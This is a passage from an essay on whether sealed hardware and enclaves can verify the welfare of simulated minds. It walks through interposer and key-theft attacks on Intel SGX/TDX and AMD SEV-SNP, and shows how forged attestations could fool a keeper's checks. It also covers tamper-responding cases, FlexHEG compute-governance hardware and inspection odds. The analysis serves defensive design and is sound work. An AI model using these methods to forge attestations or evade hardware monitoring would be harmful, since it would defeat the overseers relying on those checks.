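if s₁ ≈ s₂ and verdict(s₁) = verdict(s₂), then next(s₁) ≈ next(s₂)

where next(s) is the state after one more step. If two minds both pass, the observer must not be able to tell which of them the check examined.

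The amount of work might not be a serious obstacle in the far future. The example community's 10,000 minds live through 20 years in about 17.5 hours. At seL4's rate of effort per line, a kernel with 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years to verify, or a little more than two years of the whole community's time. This estimate is probably too low, because large programs are harder to verify per line and the minds could not divide the work perfectly.

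A more serious difficulty is that a proof applies to a mathematical model of a machine. Klein and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked correctly. If "looks the same from outside" covers only the messages an enclave sends, the condition above can hold while a host reads secrets from the cache, as in TDXRay. A verified program can also fail if its writes never reach memory, as in Fabricked. The proof therefore has to cover the caches, the timing and the network inside the chip. The *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes one such network, the Infinity Fabric, as too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale. That judgement depends on the network's design and today's methods, so it need not apply to a keeper that can choose a simpler design.

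A chip without speculative execution would rule out attacks like Foreshadow. If it also ran only one mind at a time and shared no caches with other programs, a host would have much less to observe. Accelerators might lose less speed than ordinary processors by giving up speculation, because they rely mainly on doing many calculations at once rather than on guessing ahead. Even if the design halved their speed, the example community could still run 5,000 minds.

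However, everything the security depends on has to be simple. AMD's security processor is an Arm Cortex-A5, a small and fairly simple design, but Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all got around it by exploiting the complicated network that connects it to the rest of the chip.

The community may also become more capable, because AI can help with defence as well as attack. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software and repaired 43 of them. Flaws in a finished chip are harder to repair, and some may be impossible to fix with new firmware.

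Time also favours the attacker. Once the keeper has delivered a chip, its circuits no longer change, but the community can keep studying them. If all its minds worked on the problem, they could spend 10,000 years on it in every calendar year. Suppose they have only a 1% chance each year of finding a way in that the keeper doesn't know about. The chance that they find at least one within 50 years is

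1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39%

The keeper could replace the chips regularly, but any other community with the same design could find a flaw and share or sell it.

A proof that covered the whole chip would change these odds, because extra years of searching can't turn up a flaw that doesn't exist. It would also help a community that distrusts a much cleverer keeper. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a short program can check one, so the keeper could design the chip and supply the proof, and the community could verify it with a checker it had written itself. The community would still need to understand what had been proved, since a keeper could hide a trap in an overly complicated specification. Both sides would also have to confirm that the factory had built the chip as designed. Even a perfect proof about the chip's software and circuits would not stop somebody from opening the case and attacking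 the chip with tools.

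## What changes when the community owns the machines?

Companies mostly use enclaves on computers in someone else's building. A hospital, for example, might rent a cloud server and want to keep the cloud company's administrators out of its patients' records. The server is behind locked doors, and a cloud company caught soldering wires to its customers' machines would lose their business. Chip makers can therefore concentrate on hostile software and rely on the cloud company for physical security. In the proposal, the community under inspection owns the building and employs the guards. It can open any machine, keep it open for years, and try another if it breaks the first.

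Intel and AMD both exclude people who tamper with the hardware from their threat models, which set out the attackers a product should withstand. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the encryption in Intel's server chips keeps data secret only from a physical attacker who sees the encrypted data once, and not while it is changing. It therefore protects against a thief who pulls out a memory module, but not against an owner who watches the wires day after day.

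Researchers have since demonstrated a physical attack called TEE.fail, but AMD and Intel still treat such attacks as out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no countermeasures because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement". The Hacker News (2025) reports advice to run servers in secure physical environments. Following that advice would leave the keeper to protect hardware that may hold evidence of the keeper's own violations.

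Intel also declined to list two earlier attacks of this kind in the CVE catalogue, the public register of security flaws. A keeper that rejects chips with outdated firmware won't reject a chip over a flaw that the maker doesn't plan to fix, because that flaw never makes the chip's firmware outdated.

The makers' decision to exclude physical attacks is disputed even for cloud customers. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) point out in *DDRop* that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and they list technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion as ways for an attacker to reach a machine. A customer might reasonably accept those risks as small, but the keeper can't, because the community has physical access from the first day.

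### Four attacks on the memory wires

A server's memory comes on modules that plug into slots on the motherboard. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or alter the traffic. Researchers published the interposer attacks WireTap and Battering RAM in September 2025, TEE.fail in October 2025 and DDRop in September 2026. These attacks involve two generations of memory, the older DDR4 and the current DDR5.

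WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic, WireTap on DDR4 and TEE.fail on DDR5. Both exploit repeating patterns in the servers' memory encryption. An attacker who learns which pattern belongs to which value can build a dictionary and use it to read later traffic without finding the encryption key.

*Poster*, a conference summary of TEE.fail by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, shows how this reveals a signing key. To sign a message, a program picks a new secret number k and multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by it. To save time, the program first fills a table with multiples of the point, then works through k a few bits at a time, using the table entry that matches those bits. The attackers make a dictionary of the encrypted entries and see which one the program uses at each step. If the program takes four bits at a time, the table has 16 entries, and 64 steps reveal a 256-bit k.

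In the widely used signature method ECDSA, the signature is a pair of numbers r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(z + r·d) mod N

Here z is a hash of the message, N is a public constant and d is the secret key. Anyone who knows k can rearrange this to

d = r⁻¹(s·k − z) mod N

So a single signature is enough. The usual defense against side channels is to write programs whose timing and memory accesses don't depend on secrets. That doesn't prevent this attack, because the encrypted values themselves reveal the secret. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program written this way on AMD's Zen 5 chips, which hide encrypted memory from the hypervisor but not from someone tapping the wires.

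Chuang and colleagues built their attack equipment for under $1,000, using tweezers, a simple soldering iron and outdated second-hand logic analysers, which record electrical signals. For comparison, they cite an estimate of about $170,000 for the kind of set-up used in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, an earlier paper in which Lee, Jung and colleagues recorded which addresses an enclave used. The cheaper equipment could watch only one memory channel, while an Intel server needs at least 16 channels before TDX or SGX will turn on. Chuang and colleagues therefore changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on the channel they were watching. A community that controls both the hardware and the software could do the same.

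Battering RAM and DDRop alter the traffic. The Battering RAM interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team works. It behaves normally while the machine starts up and the firmware checks for two addresses that lead to the same place. The researchers write on their website that it can later redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls "with just a flip of a switch" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025).

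On Intel's chips, the team copied encrypted data from a victim's enclave into an enclave of their own. The data decrypted correctly there because all SGX enclaves on a machine share one memory encryption key. Keysight, a maker of electronic test equipment, reports that on AMD's chips the team recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. The security processor then attested that the malicious machine was legitimate. A community could use the same method to run a more lenient welfare check while the attestation showed the measurement of the agreed one.

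DDR5 sends addresses in a different format, which makes this kind of redirection impractical. DDRop drops writes instead. Each command to a memory module carries an error-checking bit. The interposer corrupts this bit, so the module discards the command, and the interposer blocks the module's error alert. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded and later reads the old data. If the welfare check tried to replace "above the floor" with "below the floor", the old result could stay in place.

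The DDRop team used this to take over Intel TDX. A page table determines which physical memory a virtual machine can reach, and TDX fills each new one with blanks before using it. DDRop drops those writes, so entries that the attacker prepared earlier remain in the table. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any physical address, including where TDX stores its own measurement. The researchers overwrote that measurement with the one for a trusted program, and TDX signed a valid report containing it.

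They could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copy out its memory unencrypted. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 99.9%. Afterwards they restored the original data, and the virtual machine kept running with no sign of tampering. The Hacker News reports that the researchers call DDRop the first active interposer attack on DDR5. The parts for one interposer system cost $159, not counting research or assembly.

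| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the interposer does | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Reads traffic | Stole keys from Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Read and changed SGX memory, and forged AMD SEV-SNP attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads traffic | Stole attestation secrets from Intel SGX and TDX, and signing keys from a program under SEV-SNP |
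| DDRop | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Read protected TDX memory and forged TDX attestations |

The WireTap figure comes from *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* (Underhill, 2025). DDRop also affects SEV-SNP, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited.

None of these costs would deter a community that can afford 10,000 accelerators. Fitting each accelerator with a DDRop interposer would cost about $1.6 million in total for parts at the published price, but a community that stole a key might need to open only one machine.

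### One key that vouches for 10,000 machines

A keeper that accepts an attestation from any genuine chip with current firmware could be fooled by a forged one. TEE.fail extracted the certification key, for which Intel publishes a certificate, from machines that Intel's system rated fully up to date. The researchers used that key to approve attestation keys they had made themselves, and could then sign any report on any computer, without an enclave.

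Such a report would pass all five of the keeper's checks. The certificates lead to Intel's root key because the stolen key is real. The forger fills in the current firmware version and the measurement of the agreed welfare check. The keeper's random number is fresh because the forger signs after receiving it, and the last value matches because the forger made up the secret behind it. The keeper would then encrypt its inspection schedule for an ordinary program that the community can read and change. That program could then sign passing verdicts for all 10,000 accelerators, although 9,999 had never been opened.

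The attack also worked against GPU protections. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as if that GPU were in their own, then ran GPU work without any protection. They didn't have to steal the GPU's key because they could forge the processor's report, which is supposed to show that trustworthy software has checked the GPU.

Attackers have also stolen attestation keys without opening a machine. Foreshadow did so in 2018, and *SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, later used another leak in Intel's processors to get a key that made fake enclaves look genuine. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a worse theft from AMD's third generation of server chips. The researchers ran their own code on the security processor, then exploited weak access controls to read the secret seed behind the chip's attestation keys. Those keys depend on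 the seed and the firmware version, so anyone with the seed can work out the keys for newer versions too. Installing a fix would not make the chip trustworthy again, because the seed is fixed in the hardware.

Making the chips harder to open would help surprisingly little while any genuine chip will do. Suppose only 1% of attempts to extract a key succeed, and every failure destroys the chip. After n attempts, the chance of having at least one key is

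1 − 0.99^n

About 230 attempts would give the community a 90% chance of success and use up a little over 2% of its accelerators. If each key could sign reports only for its own chip, forging reports for 100 accelerators would take about 10,000 attempts on average, which would use up the entire stock.

### Rivals who already share secrets through enclaves

Blockchains come closest to a real test of the proposal. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together, though their owners may not trust each other. Some require each member to run an enclave so that members can process private data without seeing it. Chuang and colleagues note that many of these networks let anyone with a valid attestation join from anywhere. So the person who might profit from reading the private data in an enclave often has the machine at home.

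Secret Network, which runs programs on encrypted data, relied on one master key that every validator (a computer that helps maintain the blockchain) kept in its SGX enclave. SGX.Fail, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, in *SoK*, examined what happened to this key after flaws in Intel's SGX became public. According to the project's website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, the network was vulnerable to two flaws published on 9 August 2022, either of which might have let an attacker extract the key. Researchers discovered the problem that October and the developers then patched it, according to Blockworks' *Secret Network Crypto Transactions Not So Secret After All*.

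The key would have decrypted every private transaction since that version of the blockchain began. Nobody can say how many people had already obtained it, and changing it later would not make the old transactions private again. The network's developers could have obtained it too. Secret Network's documentation page *Network level* acknowledged that the company signing the enclave's program could work out the key without users being able to see or stop it.

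Van Schaik and colleagues partly blame slow updates. A network that rejects every outdated machine excludes honest members still waiting for a fix, but accepting those machines also admits attackers. The keeper would face the same choice after each new flaw. It could reject outdated accelerators at once and have no valid verdicts for the minds on them, or wait and receive verdicts it could not trust.

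WireTap tested Secret Network again in 2025, along with Phala Network, Crust Network and IntegriTEE. Secret Network replied that the vulnerability was in Intel's chips, that an earlier upgrade had reduced the risk and that users' data was safe. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues then read a private key directly from one validator's enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the entire network, without forging an attestation.

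They also broke the protections of BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could see other people's trades before they went through and secretly profit by trading first. A community that read the inspection schedule would have a similar advantage over the keeper.

The networks have responded in different ways. Hacken, a security firm, reports that Phala replaced SGX with TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing. TEE.fail also broke that combination, using Phala's own software for running programs in TDX. Secret Network temporarily stopped admitting new members, drew up a list of approved machines and changed its secret seeds. Oasis said it was unaffected because it used the original SGX architecture and restricted which machines could manage its keys.

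Jean-Louis, Li and colleagues (2024) conclude from Secret Network's exposure in 2022 that designers should divide secrets into compartments and replace keys regularly. The proposal can follow this advice by giving each accelerator its own random seed and key for signing verdicts. A community that read one enclave would then learn only one of the 10,000 inspection schedules.

However, the keeper is in a weaker position than a user of these networks. People who stop trusting a blockchain can take their money elsewhere, and honest rivals might notice if a member of the network cheats. In the proposal, one party that might cheat owns all the machines, and a created mind can't move to another computer on its own.

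### Registers, revocation and proof of place

The keeper can register each chip at the factory and accept only one stream of reports from each, so that nobody can use one stolen key to vouch for every machine. Chuang and colleagues recommend a similar list of approved processors for blockchains, but approval there means that a processor is known to be in a secure place. A list of the community's chips would show which chips the community has, but not whether the community has opened them.

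Registration would force the community to attack each machine whose reports it wanted to forge, but that might not take long. Schneier (2025) reports in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the TEE.fail attack takes three minutes. At that rate, attacking every accelerator in the example would take 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous work. Reading out and testing the keys would probably add time, but a community could spread the work over several years.

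The keeper can also revoke a stolen key, refusing anything signed with it from then on, but it first has to learn of the theft. It might see one chip's key signing reports for two machines at once, or find the key for sale. But a signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like one made by the chip, and a careful community would use each stolen key to sign reports only for the chip it came from. The keeper could revoke a whole model of chip as a precaution, but this would cut off every honest community that used it and might leave thousands of minds without a working check.

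Another option is to tie keys to places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a confidential virtual machine is running in a particular data centre, and some blockchains have begun to require evidence that a machine belongs to a known cloud company. Intel suggests a similar approach for its own chips, in which an owner shows which machines it controls by identifying the certificates it holds. As with organisations that vouch for their own machines, this doesn't help a keeper that distrusts the owner.

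Measuring how quickly a chip replies would not rule out a stolen key either. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within a millisecond of the request must come from less than 150 kilometres away. But a computer in the next room using the stolen key could reply just as quickly.

The location would mean more if someone outside the community guarded the building. Hacken notes that relying on cloud companies makes physical attacks harder but requires trust in the companies and their staff. If the community moved its accelerators to a neutral data centre, the guards could open the machines or cut the power to everyone living on them. The community would lose full control of its own computers, and keeping that control was one reason to prefer enclaves to ordinary inspections.

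### What better memory protection would cost

No software update can repair these weaknesses in existing chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption in its current processors through microcode, and SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also ruled out a software or firmware fix. A new chip could protect its memory much better, but it would need different protections against different attacks.

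| Protection | Against WireTap and TEE.fail | Against Battering RAM | Against DDRop | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption that changes with every write | Yes | Not alone | Not alone | Space and traffic for counters |
| Intel's stronger integrity mode | No | Partly | Partly | Less room for error correction |
| Encryption that changes with every write, plus an integrity tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slower memory and less usable space |
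| SecDDR's protected tags | Not alone | Probably | Probably | New memory chips with secret keys |

Encryption that changes with every write makes a dictionary useless, but it doesn't stop a replay on its own.

The tags in Intel's stronger integrity mode depend on the key of the virtual machine that owns the data, so the processor can detect one virtual machine writing over another's memory. DDRop therefore couldn't switch a victim into debug mode, but it could still forge the measurement of the attacker's own virtual machine, because the forged data carried the right key. The mode adds no memory traffic, since the tags are stored in space normally used for error-correcting codes, but the smaller space for those codes limits how reliable the memory can be. Battering RAM broke machines with Intel's third-generation Xeons. The mode starts with the fifth generation, so the owners of those machines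 would have to buy new processors to get it.

An integrity tree would detect both Battering RAM and DDRop, but the slowdown estimated earlier could leave the example community able to run only 6,100 to 8,400 minds at full speed. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues designed SecDDR to avoid most of this slowdown. SecDDR should also detect a dropped write, because the processor would advance its counter while the memory module did not. The design adds circuitry only to the chips that store error-correction data, so the other memory chips on a module could stay unchanged.

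Intel already provides freshness where it requires little tracking. Johnson and colleagues explain that the link between two processors in the same server uses counter-based encryption with protection against tampering and replay. Messages on the link arrive in order, so each end tracks only a few counters. Memory requires far more tracking because the processor may read any of billions of stored items, in any order and perhaps months later, and needs the latest counter for each one. Intel gave up freshness for memory to offer cloud customers more capacity at higher speed. A chip built for a welfare floor could keep freshness and accept less capacity and lower speed.

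Even then, someone watching the wires could see which addresses the processor uses, as Lee and colleagues did. A designer could avoid plug-in modules by putting the memory in the same package as the processor. Many accelerators already do this with their fastest memory, though it holds far less than the 100 terabytes a mind might need. The community would then have to cut into the package to reach the wires, which would require more than basic soldering tools.

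## Can a sealed case expose or stop tampering?

Every interposer attack requires opening the machine, so the keeper could insist on a sealed case around each accelerator, its memory and its keys. A tamper-evident case shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-resistant case is hard to open, for example because its chips are set in tough resin. A tamper-responding case detects an intrusion and erases the secrets inside before the intruder can reach them.

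Tamper resistance only delays an attacker, and the community may have centuries to keep trying. Tamper evidence helps only if an inspector comes to look, and it deters only a community that wants to hide what it does. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat when they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who openly break an agreement. They think visible evidence of tampering can support claims about what a machine has already done, but they want an automatic response to support promises about what it will do. A welfare floor needs both evidence and an automatic response, because an inspector who finds a broken seal months later can't undo what a mind has suffered in the meantime.

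### Seals, meshes and keys made from the case

A seal is useful only if nobody can replace it with a copy. Numbered stickers are easy to print, so better seals use random patterns that even their makers can't reproduce. Near the end of the Cold War, Sandia National Laboratories in the United States developed a tag made of shiny mineral particles in clear plastic. An inspector photographs the tag under light from several directions and compares the glints with earlier photographs. Glitter nail polish over a screw works much the same way.

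Petrie and Aarne would combine seals with the cameras that data centres already have. They note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's machines unnoticed.

A tamper-responding case usually has a mesh of thin conducting tracks in its walls. A circuit keeps measuring the tracks' resistance or capacitance (how much charge they hold), and a drill that cuts or moves a track changes the reading. Other sensors can detect radiation, lasers, odd voltages and abnormal temperatures. Cold may be a sign of an attack because a chilled memory chip keeps its contents longer after losing power. The circuit needs a battery, since an intruder could otherwise disable it by unplugging the machine before drilling.

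*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes a design that works without continuous power. No two meshes leave the factory exactly alike, and these small differences form a physically unclonable function, or PUF, which serves as the object's fingerprint. In simplified form, the circuit computes a key

K = H(correct(c))

where c is the list of capacitance measurements and "correct" removes small measuring errors. The key K decrypts all the other secrets in the case. The circuit doesn't store K while the power is off, so if somebody drills through the mesh, c changes and nobody can compute K again.

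Petrie and Aarne estimate that this protection might take seconds to compute the key, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds. The key also travels along wires inside the chip whenever the machine uses it, and an intruder who reached those wires could read it. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining both methods and arranging the mesh so that nobody can reach the wires without destroying the mesh.

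A simpler alarm can protect a whole server. The system in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) sends radio waves between antennas inside the machine and detects changes in the signal. It detected needles less than a millimetre thick, including during a ten-day test on a running server. Moving fans also change the signal, so *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a surface with adjustable reflections and tunes it to make detection more reliable and sensitive. Operators can fit such a system to existing servers and reset it after a repair. However, ten days is a short trial for a device that would have to guard minds for centuries, and the community could devise far more inventive attacks than a robot pushing in needles.

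### How earlier sealed devices failed

In *Tamper Resistance: a Cautionary Note* (1996), Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn collected attacks on smart cards and other small security chips. Attackers could dissolve a chip's packaging in acid and touch its circuits with fine needles, or briefly disturb its power supply so that it skipped the instruction protecting a secret. One chip, which a government signals agency had called the most secure processor generally available, encrypted its external memory one byte at a time. Because each byte had only 256 possible values, Kuhn could feed the chip guesses and watch its reactions until he could make it output its own program.

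IBM's 4758, introduced in 1997, was much better protected. It was a plug-in card with its own processor for handling keys. Tech Monitor reported that it was the first product to reach Level 4, the top level of the US government standard FIPS 140-1. The card erased its secrets when its sensors detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme temperatures.

In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted keys from a 4758 without opening it. They used a series of permitted commands to make IBM's banking software on the card export strong keys encrypted under a much weaker one. An insider with one specific permission needed about 20 minutes with the card, then about two days to crack the weak key with a $995 circuit board. IBM later corrected the software. The tamper sensors had nothing to detect, and the certificate covered only the hardware and the basic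 software beneath the banking program. A sealed case would also fail to protect against a flaw in the commands that the welfare check accepts.

The current version of the standard is FIPS 140-3. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, Level 3 requires seals that an inspector can tell apart, and either protection against abnormal operating conditions or rigorous testing under them. Level 4 requires tamper detection and response over the entire enclosure, and protection against deliberately induced faults. NIST, the US standards agency, scheduled certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026.

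Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a Level 4 rating on sale in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines, and nobody had publicly broken any of them. This is encouraging, but the makers publish little about their defences, so outsiders can't easily judge how hard anyone has tried. Petrie and Aarne believe a state could probably break into even the best current cases, and they find it difficult to estimate how much each additional case would cost the attacker.

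The existing devices are also much easier to enclose than an accelerator. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave the case through its walls or openings that an intruder might use. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that blocks any straight path inside, or keeping the cooling liquid in a closed loop and transferring its heat at the wall. If a mind needs 100 terabytes of memory, the case would have to hold about 400 memory modules of 256 gigabytes each.

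### FlexHEG

The most developed plan for sealing accelerators is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which a three-part report set out in June 2025. FlexHEG grew out of an idea by the researcher David Dalrymple, and the British research agency ARIA commissioned the report. The first part, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), proposes FlexHEG as a way for rival states to make promises about AI that others can verify.

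Each case holds an accelerator, its memory and a guarantee processor, a small chip with a published design that monitors the accelerator. In the stronger version, everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this chip. The chip encrypts outgoing data so that only approved cases can read it, which lets the chip control which machines work together. It can also read the accelerator's memory and repeat a random sample of its calculations to check whether the owner has described the work truthfully. For these checks, Petrie and Aarne would like the chip to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an NVIDIA Blackwell accelerator.

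The guarantee processors sign claims about their own machines and combine them. If three machines contributed X, Y and Z operations to a result, the processors can produce a combined claim that the total is X + Y + Z, or only that it is below some limit L. In a welfare check, they could combine 10,000 verdicts into one in the same way.

Adding up the operations takes some care because machines pass results back and forth. Suppose machine A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each machine kept only a running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. FlexHEG therefore keeps a separate count cᵢ for every machine i. When a message arrives with a count cᵢ′, the receiver updates its own record:

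cᵢ ← max(cᵢ, cᵢ′), total = Σ cᵢ

A then records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. At about 30 bytes per machine, the list for the example community would take up only 300 kilobytes.

Such totals could support the resource accounting described earlier. If the signed claims left some of the accelerators' capacity unexplained, the keeper would have to find out whether that capacity had been idle or had run hidden minds. The claims would still not cover chips outside the cases or reveal minds disguised as other programs.

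If someone tampers with a case, the alarm wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that signs claims. It can also disable the accelerator for good. Petrie and Aarne consider doing this with charged capacitors that send a destructive voltage through it, tiny built-in links that permanently change its circuits, or a reactive material that burns the chip. The alarm would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could also block the accelerator unless the owner installed an approved update about every three months. Who writes the processor's rules depends on who controls the keys.

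Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. Dalrymple originally imagined devices so reliable that no authority would need to know where they were. He and his co-authors now think this is unlikely to be achievable, at least at first, and call occasional physical inspections "likely a practical necessity". Petrie and Aarne add that a state involved in designing or making the cases might hide a weakness in them, and that checking complicated claims automatically still needs substantial research. Their estimates for the main parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years. They think deployment could follow within two to four years if the parts fit existing machines easily, but would take longer if chip designers had to build them in.

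The one prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail, which tests the monitoring, not the case. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says this kind of on-chip metering still requires research. Ansari also warns that a single guarantee processor is a single point of failure, and that nobody has published the overhead of passing all of an accelerator's traffic through it. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting the traffic between accelerators would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, but their estimate leaves out the other checks.

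### When a false alarm erases a mind

A false alarm at a company ruins an accelerator and loses some work, but it could kill a created mind, because the case may hold the only key to the mind's memories. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare but set no target rate. If each case holds one mind, a yearly rate of one false alarm per 10,000 devices would kill one member of the example community each year. A rate of one per hundred would kill 100 a year, and a mind could expect to live about a century before a false alarm.

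A mind spread over several machines would be in more danger. If it ran on 100 accelerators and could not survive the loss of any one, it would have about a 1% chance of dying each year at the lower rate and a 63% chance at the higher rate. If a large case caused false alarms as rarely as a small one, putting many minds in one case wouldn't change the average number of deaths, but each false alarm would kill many minds at once.

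Random sensor noise is the easier source of false alarms to handle. Suppose the circuit takes one reading a second and the noise follows a bell curve. An alarm threshold of 6.3 standard deviations would produce about one false alarm a year per 100 devices, and a threshold of 7 would produce about one per 10,000. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold would therefore make the alarm only slightly less sensitive. But real disturbances don't follow a bell curve, and they can affect the whole building. IBM's 4769, a later relative of the 4758, makes itself permanently unusable after a suspected attack, and its owner must always keep temperature, humidity and air pressure within set limits. With cases like that, one failed cooling system could kill all 10,000 minds within hours.

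Anyone with a drill could kill a mind by attacking its case and setting off the alarm, and the community could threaten to do so if the keeper sent inspectors. Keeping the alarm circuit separate prevents the keeper from killing minds by sending a message, but it doesn't protect them from someone in the room.

| Response to an alarm | Effect on the mind | What an intruder could still obtain |
|---|---|---|
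| Erase only the signing key | Can keep running | The mind's memories and the keys that protect them |
| Erase everything, with no backup | Dies | Nothing |
| Erase everything and restore an encrypted backup | Loses the time since the last backup | Nothing from the case, but perhaps the backup key from elsewhere |
| Pause the mind and call an inspector | Notices nothing until it restarts | Whatever the intruder can extract before the inspector arrives |

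Erasing only the signing key prevents forged verdicts without destroying the mind, but it leaves the mind exposed to whoever opened the case. The community could also set off the alarm on purpose so that the machine can no longer report on the mind inside. A short operating licence like the one described earlier would limit this, because the accelerator would stop when it failed to produce a new pass.

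Backups remove most of the danger of erasure, though philosophers disagree about whether a restored mind is the same person. Since copying a whole mind could take hours, frequent backups would have to contain only what changed since the last one. The backup key has to be outside the case, where somebody might use it to wake a second copy of the mind. Whoever holds the key should release it only after a valid attestation and keep a record of which copy is active.

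Pausing the mind until an inspector arrives is gentle, but it leaves every key in the machine. If the inspector takes a month, an intruder has a month to work on the machine.

The safest combination of responses would be to erase everything in the case immediately, restore the mind from a recent backup in another sealed machine, and send an inspector to find out what happened. Disabling the opened accelerator would then not harm the mind, and would prevent the community from secretly running other minds on it. At the higher rate of false alarms, the community would need to replace about 100 accelerators a year.

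### Repairs, ageing and inspections

Accelerators fail often enough that it is hard to keep a case permanently closed. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, the example community would have almost 2,000 interruptions a year. Restarting a machine would fix some of these, but if even a quarter required a repair, somebody would have to open or replace about 500 cases a year, and each repair would be an opportunity to disguise tampering.

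The community could put spare accelerators in each case and leave the broken ones inside. If 3% failed every year, it would need about 11,600 at the start to have 10,000 left after five years. After a century only about 5% of the original accelerators would still work, so the minds would have to keep moving to new cases.

Batteries also limit a case's life. IBM (2023) describes its 4770 security module as two cards, one of which holds the battery, and defines no maintenance role. If each battery lasted ten years, the case would need a thousand replacements in 10,000 years, and a mistake during any of them could erase the secrets. Deriving the key from the mesh avoids the need for a battery, but the mesh changes as its materials age. The circuit can allow for this by gradually updating its reference measurements, but a patient intruder could then alter the mesh so slowly that each change looked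 like ageing.

Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for evidence of tampering, backed by inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and not for a case that nobody can open. This suits a community that wants privacy, because an inspector can examine the outside of a case without reading the mind inside. How often she must come depends on how much tampering the keeper is willing to miss. If she examines a randomly chosen share f of the cases, notices a broken seal with probability d, and the community has opened m cases, the chance that she finds at least one is about

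1 − (1 − f·d)^m

If the community has opened 100 cases, an inspector who examines 3% of all the cases has a 95% chance of exposing the tampering if she never overlooks a broken seal, and a 78% chance if she overlooks half of them. That may be enough for a treaty on large AI projects, but a welfare floor also protects each individual mind. If she examined 3% of the cases each year, a single opened case would go unnoticed for about 33 years on average, even if she never overlooked a broken seal.

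If an inspector examined every case once a year, the longest wait would fall to about a year or two, depending on when she reached each case. At 15 minutes per case, this would take 2,500 hours a year, a little more than a full-time job. If a mind ran a hundred times faster than a human, she would have to examine its seal every three or four days to keep the gap to one year of the mind's experience.

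The keeper would also have to protect its photographs of the seals, because anyone who could alter them could make a replacement seal look original. It would have to introduce new kinds of seal from time to time, since a pattern nobody can copy today may be easy to copy in a few centuries.

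## Could an enclave protect a mind directly, and could it hide abuse?

So far, the keeper has used the sealed hardware to learn how a mind is faring, but the hardware could also protect the mind directly. If a mind lived inside the sealed part and decided what came in and went out, the community would have far fewer ways to mistreat it. Christiano's 2021 essay *Secure homes for digital people* develops this idea, starting from the fear behind *Lena* that whoever has a person's code can run many copies of them in horrible conditions. He wants to guarantee a digital person control over their surroundings and a single life that nobody else can rewind or duplicate.

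### A private home

Christiano's digital person lives in a virtual home and controls every detail of it. When someone outside sends a message, the resident chooses whether to hear it and how it appears, for instance as a visitor in the room. The resident can visit worlds that other people run, always retreat home, and pause their own life for as long as they like. The home also contains private storage and computers. Christiano estimates that it could use terabytes of memory and teraflops of computing without adding much to the cost of running a human-like mind. A teraflop is 10^12 operations per second, or a thousandth of an accelerator in the example.

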